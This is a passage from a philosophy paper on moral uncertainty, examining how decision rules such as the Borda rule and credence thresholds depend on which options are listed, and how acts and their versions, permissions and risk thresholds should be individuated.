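But suppose Jason instead chooses a whole plan at the outset. He can keep A, switch once and hire C, switch twice and hire B, or switch three times and hire A. The Borda scores of these plans are 100, 60, −60 and −100, so he should keep A. Paying three fees to end up with A is just a worse version of keeping A, and including that plan among the options helps keeping A beat hiring C. Jason avoids the money pump either way, but whom he hires depends on whether he chooses plans or single steps.

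The Borda rule can also violate the outcast condition when there is no cycle. In the earlier example, an agent has credence 0.6 in a theory that favours A and 0.4 in one that favours B, then gains a slightly worse version of B as an option. The Borda rule selects B when the worse version is available and A when it is not. A beats both versions of B, and B beats its worse version, so there is no cycle to exploit, and a reply about money pumps does not help.

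The other reason comes from elections, where violations encourage tactical voting. If Jason's theories were voters, those who rank A first could get B hired instead of C by claiming to prefer B to A. MacAskill and colleagues point out that theories cannot lie, but people can also manipulate a result by adding or removing options, as Tideman did when he nominated Charlotte. A colleague could get Jason to hire C by persuading A to apply, or B by talking A out of it. Jason could also manipulate the result himself by deciding whether to count A as a serious candidate.

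A better defence of the Borda rule is that A's position in the rankings provides information. The consequentialist theory places A between C and B, while the other two theories rank B immediately above C. This is some evidence that the gap between B and C is larger on the consequentialist theory, and rankings alone provide no other evidence about the sizes of gaps. But Jason still knows where each theory ranked A after A takes another job. If the information was relevant before, it still is, yet the rule ignores it once A is unavailable.

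### Which rules satisfy which conditions

The table below assumes that each theory has a fixed ranking of all possible options and permits only the top-ranked options on a menu. The agent's credences also stay fixed. "Yes" means the rule always satisfies the condition, and "no" means there is at least one counterexample.

| Rule | Contraction | Expansion | Outcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | yes | yes | yes |
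| Expected choiceworthiness, one fixed scale | yes | yes | yes |
| Every-theory | yes | yes | no |
| Any-theory | yes | no | yes |
| Credence threshold between 0 and 1 | yes | no | no |
| My Favourite Option | no | no | no |
| Borda | no | no | no |
| Variance voting | no | no | no |

My Favourite Theory and expected choiceworthiness both choose the highest-ranked option on the menu, using a single ranking that does not depend on the menu. A top-ranked option therefore stays top-ranked when other options are removed. An option that ranks top on each of two menus also ranks top when the menus are combined. Removing lower-ranked options does not change which options rank top.

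Under the every-theory rule, a permissible option is at the top of every theory's ranking, so the same reasoning shows that the rule satisfies contraction and expansion consistency. The rule fails the outcast condition only when it permits nothing. For example, if x and y are the only options and two theories disagree about which is better, neither is permissible, but removing y makes x permissible.

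The any-theory rule satisfies contraction consistency because a theory that permits an option still permits it when there are fewer alternatives. It satisfies the outcast condition because deleting options that no theory ranks first doesn't change which option each theory ranks first. But it fails expansion consistency. Suppose one theory ranks the options z, x, y from best to worst, and another ranks them y, x, z. The compromise, x, is permissible against y alone because the first theory ranks x above y, and against z alone because the second ranks x above z. When all three options are available, x is impermissible because neither theory ranks it first. The drowning case has the same structure, with the compromise being to harm one bystander mildly and save eight people.

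The credence-threshold rule satisfies contraction consistency because removing other options can never lower an option's P. With equal credence in those same two rankings and a threshold of one half, the rule fails expansion consistency for the same reason as before. It also fails the outcast condition. Suppose eating out has a P of 0.5 and Alice's two near-duplicate ways of giving have 0.25 each. At the same threshold, only eating out is permissible. If she can no longer give openly, the theory that favoured open giving permits anonymous giving instead. This raises anonymous giving's P to 0.5 and makes it permissible, although the only option removed was impermissible.

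The case of Julia, the judge, shows that My Favourite Option violates all three conditions. The rule selects conviction when she can convict, acquit or order a retrial, but it selects a retrial when she cannot acquit, so it violates contraction consistency and the outcast condition. A retrial also beats acquittal by 69 to 31, so it is permissible against either alternative alone but not against both, which violates expansion consistency.

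The Borda rule violates contraction consistency and the outcast condition in Jason's case. It also violates expansion consistency in Oddie's trolley case, where doing nothing wins when the only alternative is flicking the switch, and when the only alternative is pushing the man, but loses when both alternatives are available.

With only two options, variance voting rescales every theory so that the gap between them is the same size, and the option favoured by more credence wins. If Jason's theories space the three applicants evenly, they all have the same variance, so C wins on the full menu and B wins once A is removed, as under the Borda rule. Variance voting can also violate expansion consistency. Suppose a theory with credence 0.6 assigns 2, 1 and 0 to x, y and z, and another with credence 0.4 assigns them 0, 2 and 1. Then x beats y alone and z alone, but y wins on the full menu with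 a credence-weighted total of 1.4, against 1.2 for x.

Only two rules satisfy every condition, and both have drawbacks. My Favourite Theory uses only one theory, and expected choiceworthiness requires a common scale that many theories may not have.

### When the menu should matter

People sometimes have good reasons to let other options affect their choice, so a "no" in the table is not always a fault. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) collects four examples in which a sensible person violates Chernoff's condition, which is equivalent to contraction consistency as long as the person always chooses something.

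Two of the examples come from Sen. In one, a guest chooses a pear from a tray with several pears and one apple, because it would be rude to take the last apple. If there were two apples, he would take one. In the other, a man invites a woman he has just met to have coffee, and she accepts. When he adds that they could smoke marijuana instead, she goes home.

The reasons differ in these two cases. The guest's criterion refers to the menu, since nobody can say what makes an apple the last one without mentioning the other fruit. The woman cares what sort of person she has coffee with, a criterion that doesn't refer to the menu, but she learns something about him from the extra offer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call the first case menu-dependent criteria and the second menu-dependent information.

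Their other two examples come from a 1957 book by Luce and Howard Raiffa, and illustrate the same distinction. A restaurant customer orders fish rather than steak, then switches to steak on hearing that the restaurant also serves frog's legs and fried snails. He changes his order because he learns from the extra dishes that the restaurant is good, since only good restaurants serve them. An arbitrator, on the other hand, might violate Nash's condition because he uses a menu-dependent criterion, which considers how far each party falls short of the most it could have got. If a smaller range of agreements lowers one party's maximum to what the old solution gave it, only the other party still falls short under that solution. So the arbitrator might choose a new solution that shares the disappointment.

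Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The same pattern can also arise because people don't fully perceive their own preferences. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, shows that weakening contraction consistency in a certain way amounts to dropping the assumption of full perception. This explanation doesn't apply to Jason, who knows exactly how each theory ranks the applicants.

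Moral theories can have menu-dependent criteria too, as Frances Kamm's idea of secondary permissibility shows. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you could stop it by pushing a man into its path, where he would lose only a leg. If that were the only way to save the five, pushing him would be wrong. But if you could also turn the trolley onto a side track where it would kill him, and you would otherwise do so, pushing him seems permissible, because it is better for him. Removing the option to turn the trolley therefore makes pushing him impermissible, which violates contraction consistency. Even an agent certain of Kamm's view should have a permissible set that changes in this way, so a rule that imposed contraction consistency on her would contradict her own theory.

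In Joe Horton's All or Nothing Problem, you can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save two children by making the same sacrifice. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great, but saving only one child seems wrong because you could save the other without any further sacrifice. Horton points out that these claims seem to imply that if you are not going to save both, you ought to save neither.

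If saving both were impossible, it would be permissible to do nothing or to save one. Adding the option of saving both makes it wrong to save only one but leaves doing nothing permissible. A theory that permits only the top-ranked options in a fixed ranking cannot give these verdicts. It would have to rank doing nothing and saving one equally, so any option that made one of them wrong would also make the other wrong. These verdicts violate none of the three conditions, so a theory can depend on which options are available in an important way that the table does not show.

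Horton's case also shows that the table's entry for expected choiceworthiness depends on the word "fixed". If we score options by how wrong they are, saving one child scores 0 when saving both is impossible and less than 0 when saving both is possible. Averaging scores across theories cannot guarantee consistency if the scores change with the available options.

Pummer's (2019) proposed solution, in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, is that you ought to save both children or neither, but if you are not going to save both, you may still save one. Edward, in *Farewell to arms?*, instead challenges a principle that the problem depends on and that Horton regards as beyond dispute.

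If Pummer is right, it matters why an option is missing from the menu. An agent who cannot save both children does nothing wrong by saving one, but an agent who could save both and refuses has only a conditional permission to save one. If she deleted "save both" from her menu because she had decided against it, a rule based only on the menu would treat her like an agent who cannot save both.

### Permissible sets as wholes

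Barry and Tomlin propose another way the set of options can matter. They think that rules for moral uncertainty have assessed options one by one, although on some theories the range of options that morality leaves open also matters. On a theory that lets Sue do as she likes with her $30,000, she may give it all away, but requiring her to do so would be objectionable. Likewise, someone may believe that suicide is permissible because people should control the end of their own lives, and find it repugnant that morality could ever require it.

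They therefore score every possible set of options instead of every option. Under each theory, a set gets two scores, which are added together. One is the average wrongness of its options, where a permissible option scores 0 and a wrong one scores less. The other is for the set as a whole, and is below 0 if the set is too restrictive according to the theory. The agent multiplies each theory's total by her credence in that theory and adds the results. Every option in the set with the highest score is permissible.

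In their example, an agent has credence 0.4 in a consequentialist theory on which only A is permissible, B is mildly wrong (−1) and C is seriously wrong (−20). She has credence 0.6 in a non-consequentialist theory on which all three options are permissible and restrictions are undesirable. Three of the seven possible sets of options matter most.

| Set | Consequentialist theory | Non-consequentialist theory | Overall |
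|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −10 | −6 |
| A, B | −0.5 | −2 | −1.4 |
| A, B, C | −7 | 0 | −2.8 |

A and B are therefore permissible and C is not, although neither theory would permit exactly those two. In Sue's case, the proposal should let her keep some of the money but not all, which seems more reasonable than requiring her to give everything away.

MacAskill and colleagues are not persuaded by worries about demandingness. They think these worries should affect how much credence we give a demanding theory, and that using them again to choose a rule for uncertainty counts them twice. They also think cases like Sue's omit the credence she should have in the view that, all things considered, she has more reason to spend the money on herself. If that credence is included, giving everything away also carries a moral risk, and expected choiceworthiness would not automatically require it. They roughly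 estimate that keeping the money is inappropriate if one's credence in Singer's view is at least 10%, and perhaps appropriate if it is less than 1%.

Barry and Tomlin anticipate both points. They compare the charge of double counting to a case in which two professors choose who should receive a prize. One names student A. The other wants A, B and C to share the prize for their group work, and would rather give no prize than give it to one of them alone. Giving it to A because A is on both lists would misunderstand the second professor. As for Sue, many people have no credence in theories that forbid giving everything away, and even theories that tell her to favour her family would probably let her give away most of a windfall.

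The comparison with the professors seems right, since a list of permitted options does lose information. But MacAskill and colleagues have another objection that is harder to answer. They doubt that we can make sense of judgements about how bad it is for morality to be demanding, and the proposal requires theories to include such judgements. If a theory that permits Sue to keep her money is true, she may keep it, but it is not clear that the theory also implies how bad it would be for a rule about uncertainty to leave her less freedom.

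Barry and Tomlin themselves raise a further problem. Suppose the sets {D, E} and {D, F} tie for the highest score, and {D, E, F} scores lower. If the agent may choose either winning set and then any option in it, she may in effect choose any option in the lower-scoring set. They suggest that she should choose a set and stick to it, but admit that in practice this is almost the same as choosing from all three options.

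The proposal is also sensitive to splitting. Suppose the agent divides A into five equally good versions, and the corresponding sets keep their scores on the non-consequentialist theory. The set containing every option now has seven members, so its average on the consequentialist theory rises from −7 to −3, and its overall score rises to −1.2. The set without C scores about −1.27. C has therefore become permissible only because there are more ways to do something harmless, although it is still seriously wrong on the consequentialist theory. Barry and Tomlin chose averages so that a set of a thousand minor wrongs would not count as equal to a single terrible one. But an average gives every option the same weight, so extra versions of A reduce the effect of C's wrongness on the set's score.

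### Relevant changes and redescriptions

We can accommodate good reasons for menu dependence by describing options more fully. The guest at the party can take the last apple from one tray, or take an apple from the other and leave one behind. If we describe these as different options, he no longer violates contraction consistency. In the general method of Bhattacharyya and colleagues, choosing x from one menu and choosing x from another count as different options only if they differ in a feature that the chooser's criteria refer to.

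That last requirement is essential because if we included the whole menu in every option's description, no option would appear on two menus, and no rule could be inconsistent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also stress that redescription does not answer Sen's argument, because we still need to know the chooser's criteria to decide which differences count.

Under moral uncertainty, the criteria come from the theories in which the agent has credence, so we can ask whether choosing x from one menu differs, according to any of those theories, from choosing it from the other. In Kamm's case it does, because her theory distinguishes pushing a man whom you would otherwise kill from pushing a man who would otherwise be safe. In Oddie's case, no theory makes it relevant whether the switch can be flicked in a second direction. None of Jason's theories, as MacAskill and colleagues describe them, treats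 hiring C instead of B differently depending on whether A applied.

We can identify menu-dependent information by giving the agent the information without the option. If the woman learned from a friend that the man smokes marijuana, she would still go home, so it was the information that mattered. If Jason learns all about A and then hears that A has taken another job, the Borda rule still selects B. The change in his case therefore comes from the rule, not from his theories or anything he has learned.

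Near-duplicates are harder to classify. Two of Alice's theories rank open and anonymous giving in opposite orders, so dividing "give" into these two options reveals a moral difference, and My Favourite Option should be sensitive to it. But My Favourite Option lets a difference that is slight according to each theory decide whether Alice gives at all. For near-duplicates, then, we have to ask whether adding or removing an option matters according to some theory, and how much.

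## Which descriptions count as options

If every choice had one correct list of options, nobody could change a verdict by describing the options differently. Alice would have either two options or three, and if a rule gave the wrong verdict with the other number, that would be because it was applied to the wrong list. *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, notes that theories of choice and action usually start from a well-defined set of options, and that philosophers have written little about what makes something an option. Much of that work began with a problem about acts that come in several versions.

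### Acts and their versions

In the 1960s, Lars Bergström and Hector-Neri Castañeda noticed that a version of an act need not have the same consequences as the act itself. Gustafsson (2024), in *Binary act consequentialism*, gives an example. You can walk or not walk, and if you walk, you can talk or keep quiet. Walking and talking would be best, not walking would be second best, and walking in silence would be worst. But if you walked, you would in fact keep quiet. If your options are "walk" and "don't walk", you should not walk, because walking would be worse. If they are "walk and talk", "walk in silence" and "don't walk", then not walking is wrong, because you could walk and talk. The options in each set are mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive.

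The best-known case of this kind is Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986. A journal invites the professor to review a book. He is the best person to do it and has the time, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. That would be the worst outcome, because nobody would review the book.

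Jackson and Pargetter distinguish two ways to value his acceptance. Actualists consider what would happen if he accepted, including his own later failure, and conclude that he should decline. Possibilists think he should accept because they value acceptance by what he could do afterward.

On the usual form of possibilism, an act is as good as the best way of carrying it out. Gustafsson points out that the choice of menu then doesn't matter, because an act that is right on one menu is right on every menu that contains it. "Accept" has the same value as "accept and write", so accepting is better than declining however we divide the options. But if the professor took this advice and accepted, he would not in fact write the review, and nobody would review the book.

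### The case for the most specific options

Portmore (2016) argues in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility* that almost every moral theory faces this problem. He shows that three plausible claims lead to a contradiction.

- Suppose the options with the best consequences are also best in every other way that could matter morally. Then an option is permissible if and only if no other option has better consequences.
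- If you may do one thing, and you cannot do it without doing another, then you may do the other thing too.
- In some cases of the kind described in the first claim, an option has the best consequences but something it involves doing does not.

His example of the third claim is a doctor whose patient needs an injection. A proper dose would be best, no injection would be worse, and an improper dose would kill the patient. The doctor hates the patient and is forming the intention to kill him, so if she injected him, she would give the improper dose. By the first claim, she may give the proper dose. She can't do that without injecting him, so by the second claim she may inject him. But injecting him would have worse consequences than not injecting him, so by the first claim she may not inject him.

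Portmore rejects the first claim. He thinks we need the second whenever we reason from a goal to the necessary means, and that the doctor's case establishes the third. He replaces the first with maximalism, which applies a theory's basic test, such as having the best consequences, only to maximal options, those that no other option entails. One option entails another if the agent can't do the first without doing the second, as baking a pumpkin pie entails baking a pie. A non-maximal option is permissible if and only if a permissible option entails it. The doctor may inject the patient because she may give him the proper dose, which entails injecting him.

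The basic test need not be about consequences. Campbell Brown's *Maximalism and the structure of acts* (2017) notes that the same problem can arise for a Kantian who tests whether an act conforms to a universalisable maxim. An act might pass this test while a less specific act that it entails fails.

The second claim is the most disputed. Jackson and Pargetter held that the professor ought to accept and write but ought not to accept. Portmore replies that the case leaves out whether the professor can now make sure that he will write. If a firm resolution today would be enough, he should accept and make the resolution. If nothing he does today would have any effect, "accept and write" is not among his present options, and he should decline.

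This is a good reply, but it makes the menu depend on how much control the agent has. Portmore accepts this in another case. A demon will kill everyone if a golfer tees off and slices the ball, but will give everyone a tiny reward if he tees off without slicing. The golfer slices about half his shots, whatever he tries to do. If "tee off without slicing" were an option, it would be the best one, and maximalism would permit him to tee off. Portmore says it isn't an option, because the golfer can't control whether he slices.

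Maximalists also have to decide what kinds of thing count as options. In *Combinative consequentialism and the problem of act versions*, Gustafsson argues that maximalism gives the wrong prescription in some cases where it matters when you form an intention. In Portmore's version, you agree to play a game and later take two boxes, a transparent one with $1,000 and an opaque one. The opaque box contains $1 if you already intended to take both when you agreed to play, before you knew it was safe, and $1,000,001 otherwise. The same outward acts can leave you with $1,001 or $1,001,001. Portmore therefore includes forming intentions, beliefs and desires among our options, although we can't form them at will.

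### Comparing each act with its omission

Gustafsson defends an almost opposite view, binary act consequentialism, which he traces to Jeremy Bentham. On this view, an act is right if and only if its outcome is no worse than the outcome of not doing it. Each voluntary act therefore has its own menu of two options, doing it or not doing it, which replaces the single menu.

If the professor can settle now whether he will write the review, he ought to decline, because if he accepted he wouldn't write it, which would be worse. He also ought to accept and write, because that is better than not doing so. He can't do both, but Gustafsson replies that the professor can still avoid doing anything wrong. If he accepted and wrote, accepting would lead to a review, so he would no longer have an obligation to decline.

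The philosopher Jacob Ross gives a more troubling case, in which an absent-minded man is about to give his granddaughter a glass of arsenic by mistake. Drain cleaner would injure her badly but not kill her, so on the binary view he ought to give her the drain cleaner instead. Gustafsson answers that the man also ought to give her water, and that this is the only way for him to do nothing wrong.

His positive argument is that you ought to do something exactly when it would be wrong not to do it. A menu of three or more options can't include both an act and its omission, because the omission overlaps with the other options. A theory that assesses only the options on such a menu therefore can't directly explain why the omission is wrong. Maximalism has to explain it indirectly, but that seems less of a problem than saying that the grandfather ought to serve drain cleaner.

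Comparing options two at a time would remove the extra entries that distort the Borda rule. But Gustafsson's reply to the professor's dilemma depends on there being a best course of action, and there may not be one for an agent who has credence in several theories. For example, Jason's rankings of the applicants form a cycle. On a binary view that goes by total credence, hiring C is therefore right if he would otherwise hire A and wrong if he would otherwise hire B.

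### How specific a list can be

Maximalism still seems to offer a single correct set of options: the most specific things the agent can do. In 1981, David Lewis similarly defined an agent's options as the most specific propositions the agent can make true at will. Schwarz objects in *What are our options?* that anyone who can raise his hand can also make it true that he raises his hand and Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon. That proposition is more specific, so raising his hand would not count as an option on Lewis's definition.

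A description can be too specific even when the facts it includes are relevant. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines that you find a shrub that might bear blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. If "eat a blueberry" counts as an option, it may have the highest expected utility, because the description rules out poisoning. Even if the berries are blueberries, you don't know that, so the option should be "eat a berry from this shrub".

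But the menu must also distinguish everything the agent can do. Schwarz borrows Richard Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and his rifle. The marksman is in effect choosing between thousands of arrangements of his joints, most of which he could not describe.

One might object that nobody can survey such a list. Schwarz replies that decision theory need not describe conscious calculation, and that a simplified list usually does little harm because the missing details would rarely change the verdict. This is a good answer for expected choiceworthiness, because if all the sensible ways of picking the berry are about equally good, we can treat them as one option.

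A single correct menu would stop anyone from changing the verdict by redescribing the options, but it doesn't solve the problem for rules that count options. In Oddie's trolley case, Sophie would have to list every way of flicking the switch, pushing the man and standing still. Under the Borda rule, whether she should save the five might then depend on how many ways there are to push the man, which is morally irrelevant.

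There may be infinitely many maximal options, too many for the Borda rule to count. Portmore considers the options of thinking of a number greater than 1, greater than 2, and so on. Each option entails the one before, so if the series has no end, none of them is the most specific. He therefore also counts an option as maximal if the only options that entail it are "normatively equivalent" to it, meaning the same in every way that matters to what one should do. If you win a million dollars for thinking of any number above 10, infinitely many of these options may then be maximal.

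### Decisions as options

Hedden (2012), in *Options and the subjective ought*, argues that options are decisions. His example is a hiker who reaches a fast-flowing creek. Fording it would be the best thing to do, and she is able to, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden denies that she ought to ford it. He requires that an agent be able to take each of her options, that she believe she can, and that her options depend only on her beliefs and desires. He concludes from these requirements that her options are decisions. The hiker can decide to ford the creek, even if she doubts that she would reach the other side.

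Hedden defines a set of options as a maximal set of mutually exclusive propositions of the form "the agent decides now to do such-and-such", each of which the agent can bring about. More than one set may meet this definition. Alice can decide to give, and she can decide to give by card. If deciding to give by card involves deciding to give, we can divide her decisions in the same two ways as her acts.

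Koon (2020) argues in *Options Must Be External* that Hedden's requirements cannot all hold. For any agent, there could be someone in exactly the same mental state who is about to be hit by a bus she hasn't seen. She will die before she can do or decide anything, so by the ability requirement she has no options. If options depended only on mental states, the original agent would have none either. The same argument applies to everyone, so nobody would ever have any options.

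Koon keeps the ability requirement and concludes that an agent's options depend partly on the outside world. He proposes that options are exhaustive combinations of atomic movements. If options depend on the outside world, agents can be mistaken about what their options are, which matters for menu-dependent rules. Suppose that, unknown to Jason, applicant A has just taken another job. Hiring A is no longer an option, so the Borda rule selects B instead of C, and Jason has no way to know this. If his options were his decisions, deciding to hire A might still be on his menu, and the rule would still select C.

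Schwarz thinks it is roughly right to treat options as decisions, but he thinks ordinary descriptions of decisions are no better than descriptions of acts. Saying that the marksman decides to shoot at the target doesn't distinguish between the thousands of ways he could aim. Schwarz instead gives each state that controls the agent's behaviour its own label in the agent's probabilities, and the label doesn't describe anything. A robot, for example, might have a label for one of its motor commands and learn that after issuing that command it moves left 80% of the time and otherwise stays in place.

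This gives the agent a definite set of options without relying on any description. But the number of options depends on how the agent is built. A robot with a separate command for each of ten leftward speeds has ten options where a simpler robot has one, even if the speed makes no moral difference. Schwarz is concerned with expected utility, which the number of commands doesn't affect. A defender of the Borda rule would need a further reason to count commands.

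### What merging can hide

Most menus used in practice are much coarser than they should be on any of these theories. The choiceworthiness of a coarse option depends on how the agent would carry it out. Suppose you find an injured stranger. You can call an ambulance or drive her to hospital yourself, either carefully or recklessly. You have equal credence in two moral theories that measure choiceworthiness on the same scale. On the first, only outcomes matter, and both ways of driving are equally good because the time saved by speeding makes up for the danger. On the second, not endangering bystanders matters a great deal.

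| Option | Outcome theory | Bystander theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive carefully | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Drive recklessly | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| Call an ambulance | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With these three options, only driving carefully is permissible. Now suppose we merge the two ways of driving into "drive", and let p be the probability that you would drive carefully if you drove. The merged option scores 10p − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 5. If p is 0.9, driving scores 8.5 and beats calling an ambulance, which scores 6. You may therefore drive, although one way of driving scores 11 points less than calling an ambulance. If p is 0.7, driving scores 5.5, so you may not drive at all, even though driving carefully was the best of the three original options. Merging can therefore make a forbidden way of driving look permissible if p is above 11/15 (about 0.73), or make a permissible way look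 forbidden if p is below it.

These errors occur because "drive" has replaced its versions. If "drive" appeared alongside them, it would score at most 8.5 when p is 0.9, and driving carefully would still score highest, with 10. When an option's score is a weighted average of its versions' scores, it can be the highest only if every version with a positive weight ties for the highest. Schwarz mentions an argument by Jordan Howard Sobel that this holds in evidential decision theory, which uses probabilities conditional on the act, but not in causal decision theory, which uses the act's expected effects.

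Schwarz also describes a case in which you can't choose the probable version. You will get a reward if you close your eyes unintentionally and a punishment if you close them intentionally. You sensibly decide to keep them open, so if they do close, it will probably be by accident. "Close your eyes" therefore has a high expected utility, even though you can't choose to close them by accident.

Possibilism would remove p from the calculation by giving a coarse act the value of its best version. But under moral uncertainty, the best version may differ from one theory to another. Suppose a doctor can give a dying patient a light or a heavy dose of sedative, or call a specialist, which causes some delay. She has equal credence in a theory that forbids hastening death and a theory that forbids leaving a patient in avoidable pain.

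| Option | Against hastening death | Against avoidable pain | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light dose | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| Heavy dose | −20 | 10 | −5 |
| Call a specialist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sedate", valued at each theory's best version | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Both theories give "sedate" a score of 10, but for different doses. Sedating the patient therefore looks much better than calling a specialist, but the doctor has to choose a dose, and both doses are worse than calling a specialist. The every-theory rule goes wrong in the same way if each theory permits its top-ranked dose and therefore counts as permitting "sedate". Both theories then permit sedating the patient, but there is no dose that both permit.

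Maximalism can avoid this only if we first combine the theories' assessments of the specific options, and then count a coarse act as permissible when one of its versions is. If we apply maximalism to each theory separately and then combine the results, we can permit an act that the agent has no permissible way to perform.

### Permission to do something in some way

Under maximalism, permission to do a specific act implies permission to do the more general act it falls under, but not the reverse. Portmore may feed his daughter, because he may feed her a nutritious meal. He may not feed her shards of glass, although that is also a way of feeding her. *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009) discusses a less extreme case, in which a patient needs one of two drugs but would die if he took both. The doctor may give him the first drug, but may not give it together with the second, although that is also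 a way of giving him the first.

In everyday speech, permission often extends to each version. If a host says you may have tea or coffee, you can conclude that you may have tea and that you may have coffee. Philosophers and linguists call this free-choice permission. A 1941 example from the Danish philosopher Alf Ross shows that free-choice permission conflicts with the second claim in Portmore's argument.

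Suppose you may post a letter. You can't post it without making it true that you post it or burn it, so Portmore's claim implies that you may post it or burn it. The free choice principle then implies that you may burn it. The same reasoning works for any act in place of burning it, so if any act were permissible, every act would be.

Maximalists therefore have to reject free choice as a general principle. For them, "you may post it or burn it" implies only that you may do at least one of the two. The sentence sounds wrong because people who know which one you may do would normally tell you. Portmore cites Castañeda and Ralph Wedgwood for the view that Ross's case is not really a paradox.

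We could instead call an act permissible only if every version of it is permissible. We could then freely choose any version of a permissible act, but almost nothing would be permissible, since most ordinary acts have a terrible version. Everyday permissions avoid this problem because we understand them to cover only normal versions of an act, so permission to feed a child doesn't include feeding the child glass.

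When "drive" scores 8.5, the verdict is that driving is permissible given how you would probably do it, which fits neither meaning. This permission doesn't cover reckless driving, so you still have to check the version you intend to carry out.

### Which differences count

Portmore relies on the idea of normatively equivalent options to avoid listing endless equivalent versions of an option. But an agent who is unsure which moral theory is true has to ask which theory determines whether two options are equivalent.

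Elizabeth Anscombe raised a related problem in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), where she argued that Kant's test for maxims is useless without a rule for which descriptions of an act are relevant. The test is whether you could will that everyone act on your maxim, the principle behind your act. But we can describe the same act under many principles. A man who lies to a murderer about where his victim is hiding might be acting on the principle of lying when it is convenient, or of lying to murderers to save lives. The first seems to fail the test, while the second may pass.

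This question arises directly for theories that forbid types of act. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney defines deontological theories as those with constraints, which are types of option that a theory presumptively prohibits and that the agent can't justify merely by showing that every alternative would have worse consequences. In one of his cases, while in hospital on a strong painkiller, you promised to help a friend paint her house. You know all the ordinary facts but not whether the promise was binding, so you don't know whether going to a game instead would be an act of promise-breaking.

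This makes it hard to find a menu that is neutral between theories. Suppose Sophie can flick the switch to save the five, or to kill the man on the side track, whom she hates. If the results are the same, utilitarianism treats these as one option described twice. A theory on which intentions matter might permit the first and forbid the second.

She could list options separately whenever any of her theories evaluates them differently. This works if she maximizes expected choiceworthiness, but under other rules it would give too much influence to theories she hardly believes. Suppose she has a credence of one in a million in a theory on which leftward movements are slightly worse than rightward ones. She then has to list the two ways to flick the switch separately, and under the Borda rule she should do nothing, as in Oddie's case, unless the two ways share a weight. The theory's own ranking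 has almost no effect on the scores, but the theory changes the result by adding an option that every other theory also ranks.

Dividing options only where they differ morally under every theory is no better. Sophie would then have to merge the two intentions into one option because they don't differ under utilitarianism, so she couldn't evaluate them separately under the theory that forbids one of them. Using a different set of options for each theory doesn't work either, because the Borda rule and the rules that count permissions require the same options for every theory.

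A compromise would be to recognise a difference only when the theories on which it is relevant have enough total credence. But then a small rise in Sophie's credence in one of those theories could take the total past the cut-off and change her options, and so what she may do, even if what each theory implies about flicking the switch stayed the same. The choice of cut-off would also favour some theories over others, since a higher one benefits theories that draw few distinctions at the expense of those that draw many.

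## Risk thresholds: one act or several

So far, dividing an option has meant listing different versions of it, only one of which the agent can carry out. But an option can also combine several acts that she could perform separately. She might treat "lie and steal" as a single option, or decide about the lie and the theft one at a time. This matters most for absolutist theories, which forbid certain kinds of act however much good they would do. Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit.

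Absolutists must decide how to treat acts that might be of a forbidden kind. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) considers three answers. If the prohibition applies whenever there is any chance of a violation, an absolute ban on promise-breaking would forbid almost everything, because almost any act might break a promise you have forgotten. If it applies only when a violation is certain, it would almost never apply. The third answer is that it applies when the probability of a violation is above some threshold, while good enough consequences could justify an act below it. These answers correspond to the every-theory, any-theory and credence-threshold rules, and here too the threshold looks like the sensible compromise.

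### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that the compromise fails. In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten innocent people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. Your moral theory requires you to kill culpable aggressors in defence of others, but absolutely forbids killing anyone who poses a threat innocently. You don't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing. Each is innocent with probability p, independently of the other.

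Suppose p is 4% and the threshold is 5%. You may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But if you shoot both, the probability that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. So you may not shoot both.

In general, if each of two skiers has probability p of being innocent, the joint risk is 2p − p². With a threshold of 5%, the conflict arises whenever p is between about 2.5% and 5%. Smaller risks create the same conflict when there are more of them. If each skier had a 1% chance of being innocent, you could shoot five and keep the joint risk below 5%, but not six.

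It is often permissible to do either of two acts but not both, and sometimes this is harmless. In one of Huemer's examples, a bomb disposal officer can defuse a bomb by cutting the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both will detonate it. She may cut either wire, but only if she leaves the other alone. The skier case is different, because shooting one skier doesn't affect whether the other is innocent or what shooting the other would achieve. Huemer therefore proposes a more careful principle: if you may do A whether or not you do B, and may do B whether or not you do A, then you may do both. Applying a risk threshold to each act separately violates this principle.

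Obligations raise a similar problem. If the lives at stake make each shot obligatory, you ought to shoot the first skier and ought to shoot the second, but ought not to shoot both. This contradicts "ought" agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both.

Combining acts can also make them right. Huemer considers Derek Parfit's view that no amount of lesser goods can make up for the loss of one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose you can give $10,000 to each of two struggling artists or give the money to the poor. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly below the threshold, so each gift is a mistake on its own. But if you treat the two gifts as one $20,000 decision, the chance of a masterpiece is above the threshold and you should support both artists.

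### Thresholds on whole plans

One reply is to apply the threshold only to everything you do, taken together. You then have four options: shoot neither skier, only the first, only the second, or both. A maximalist would set up the choice this way, and it removes the contradiction. You may shoot either skier, but not both.

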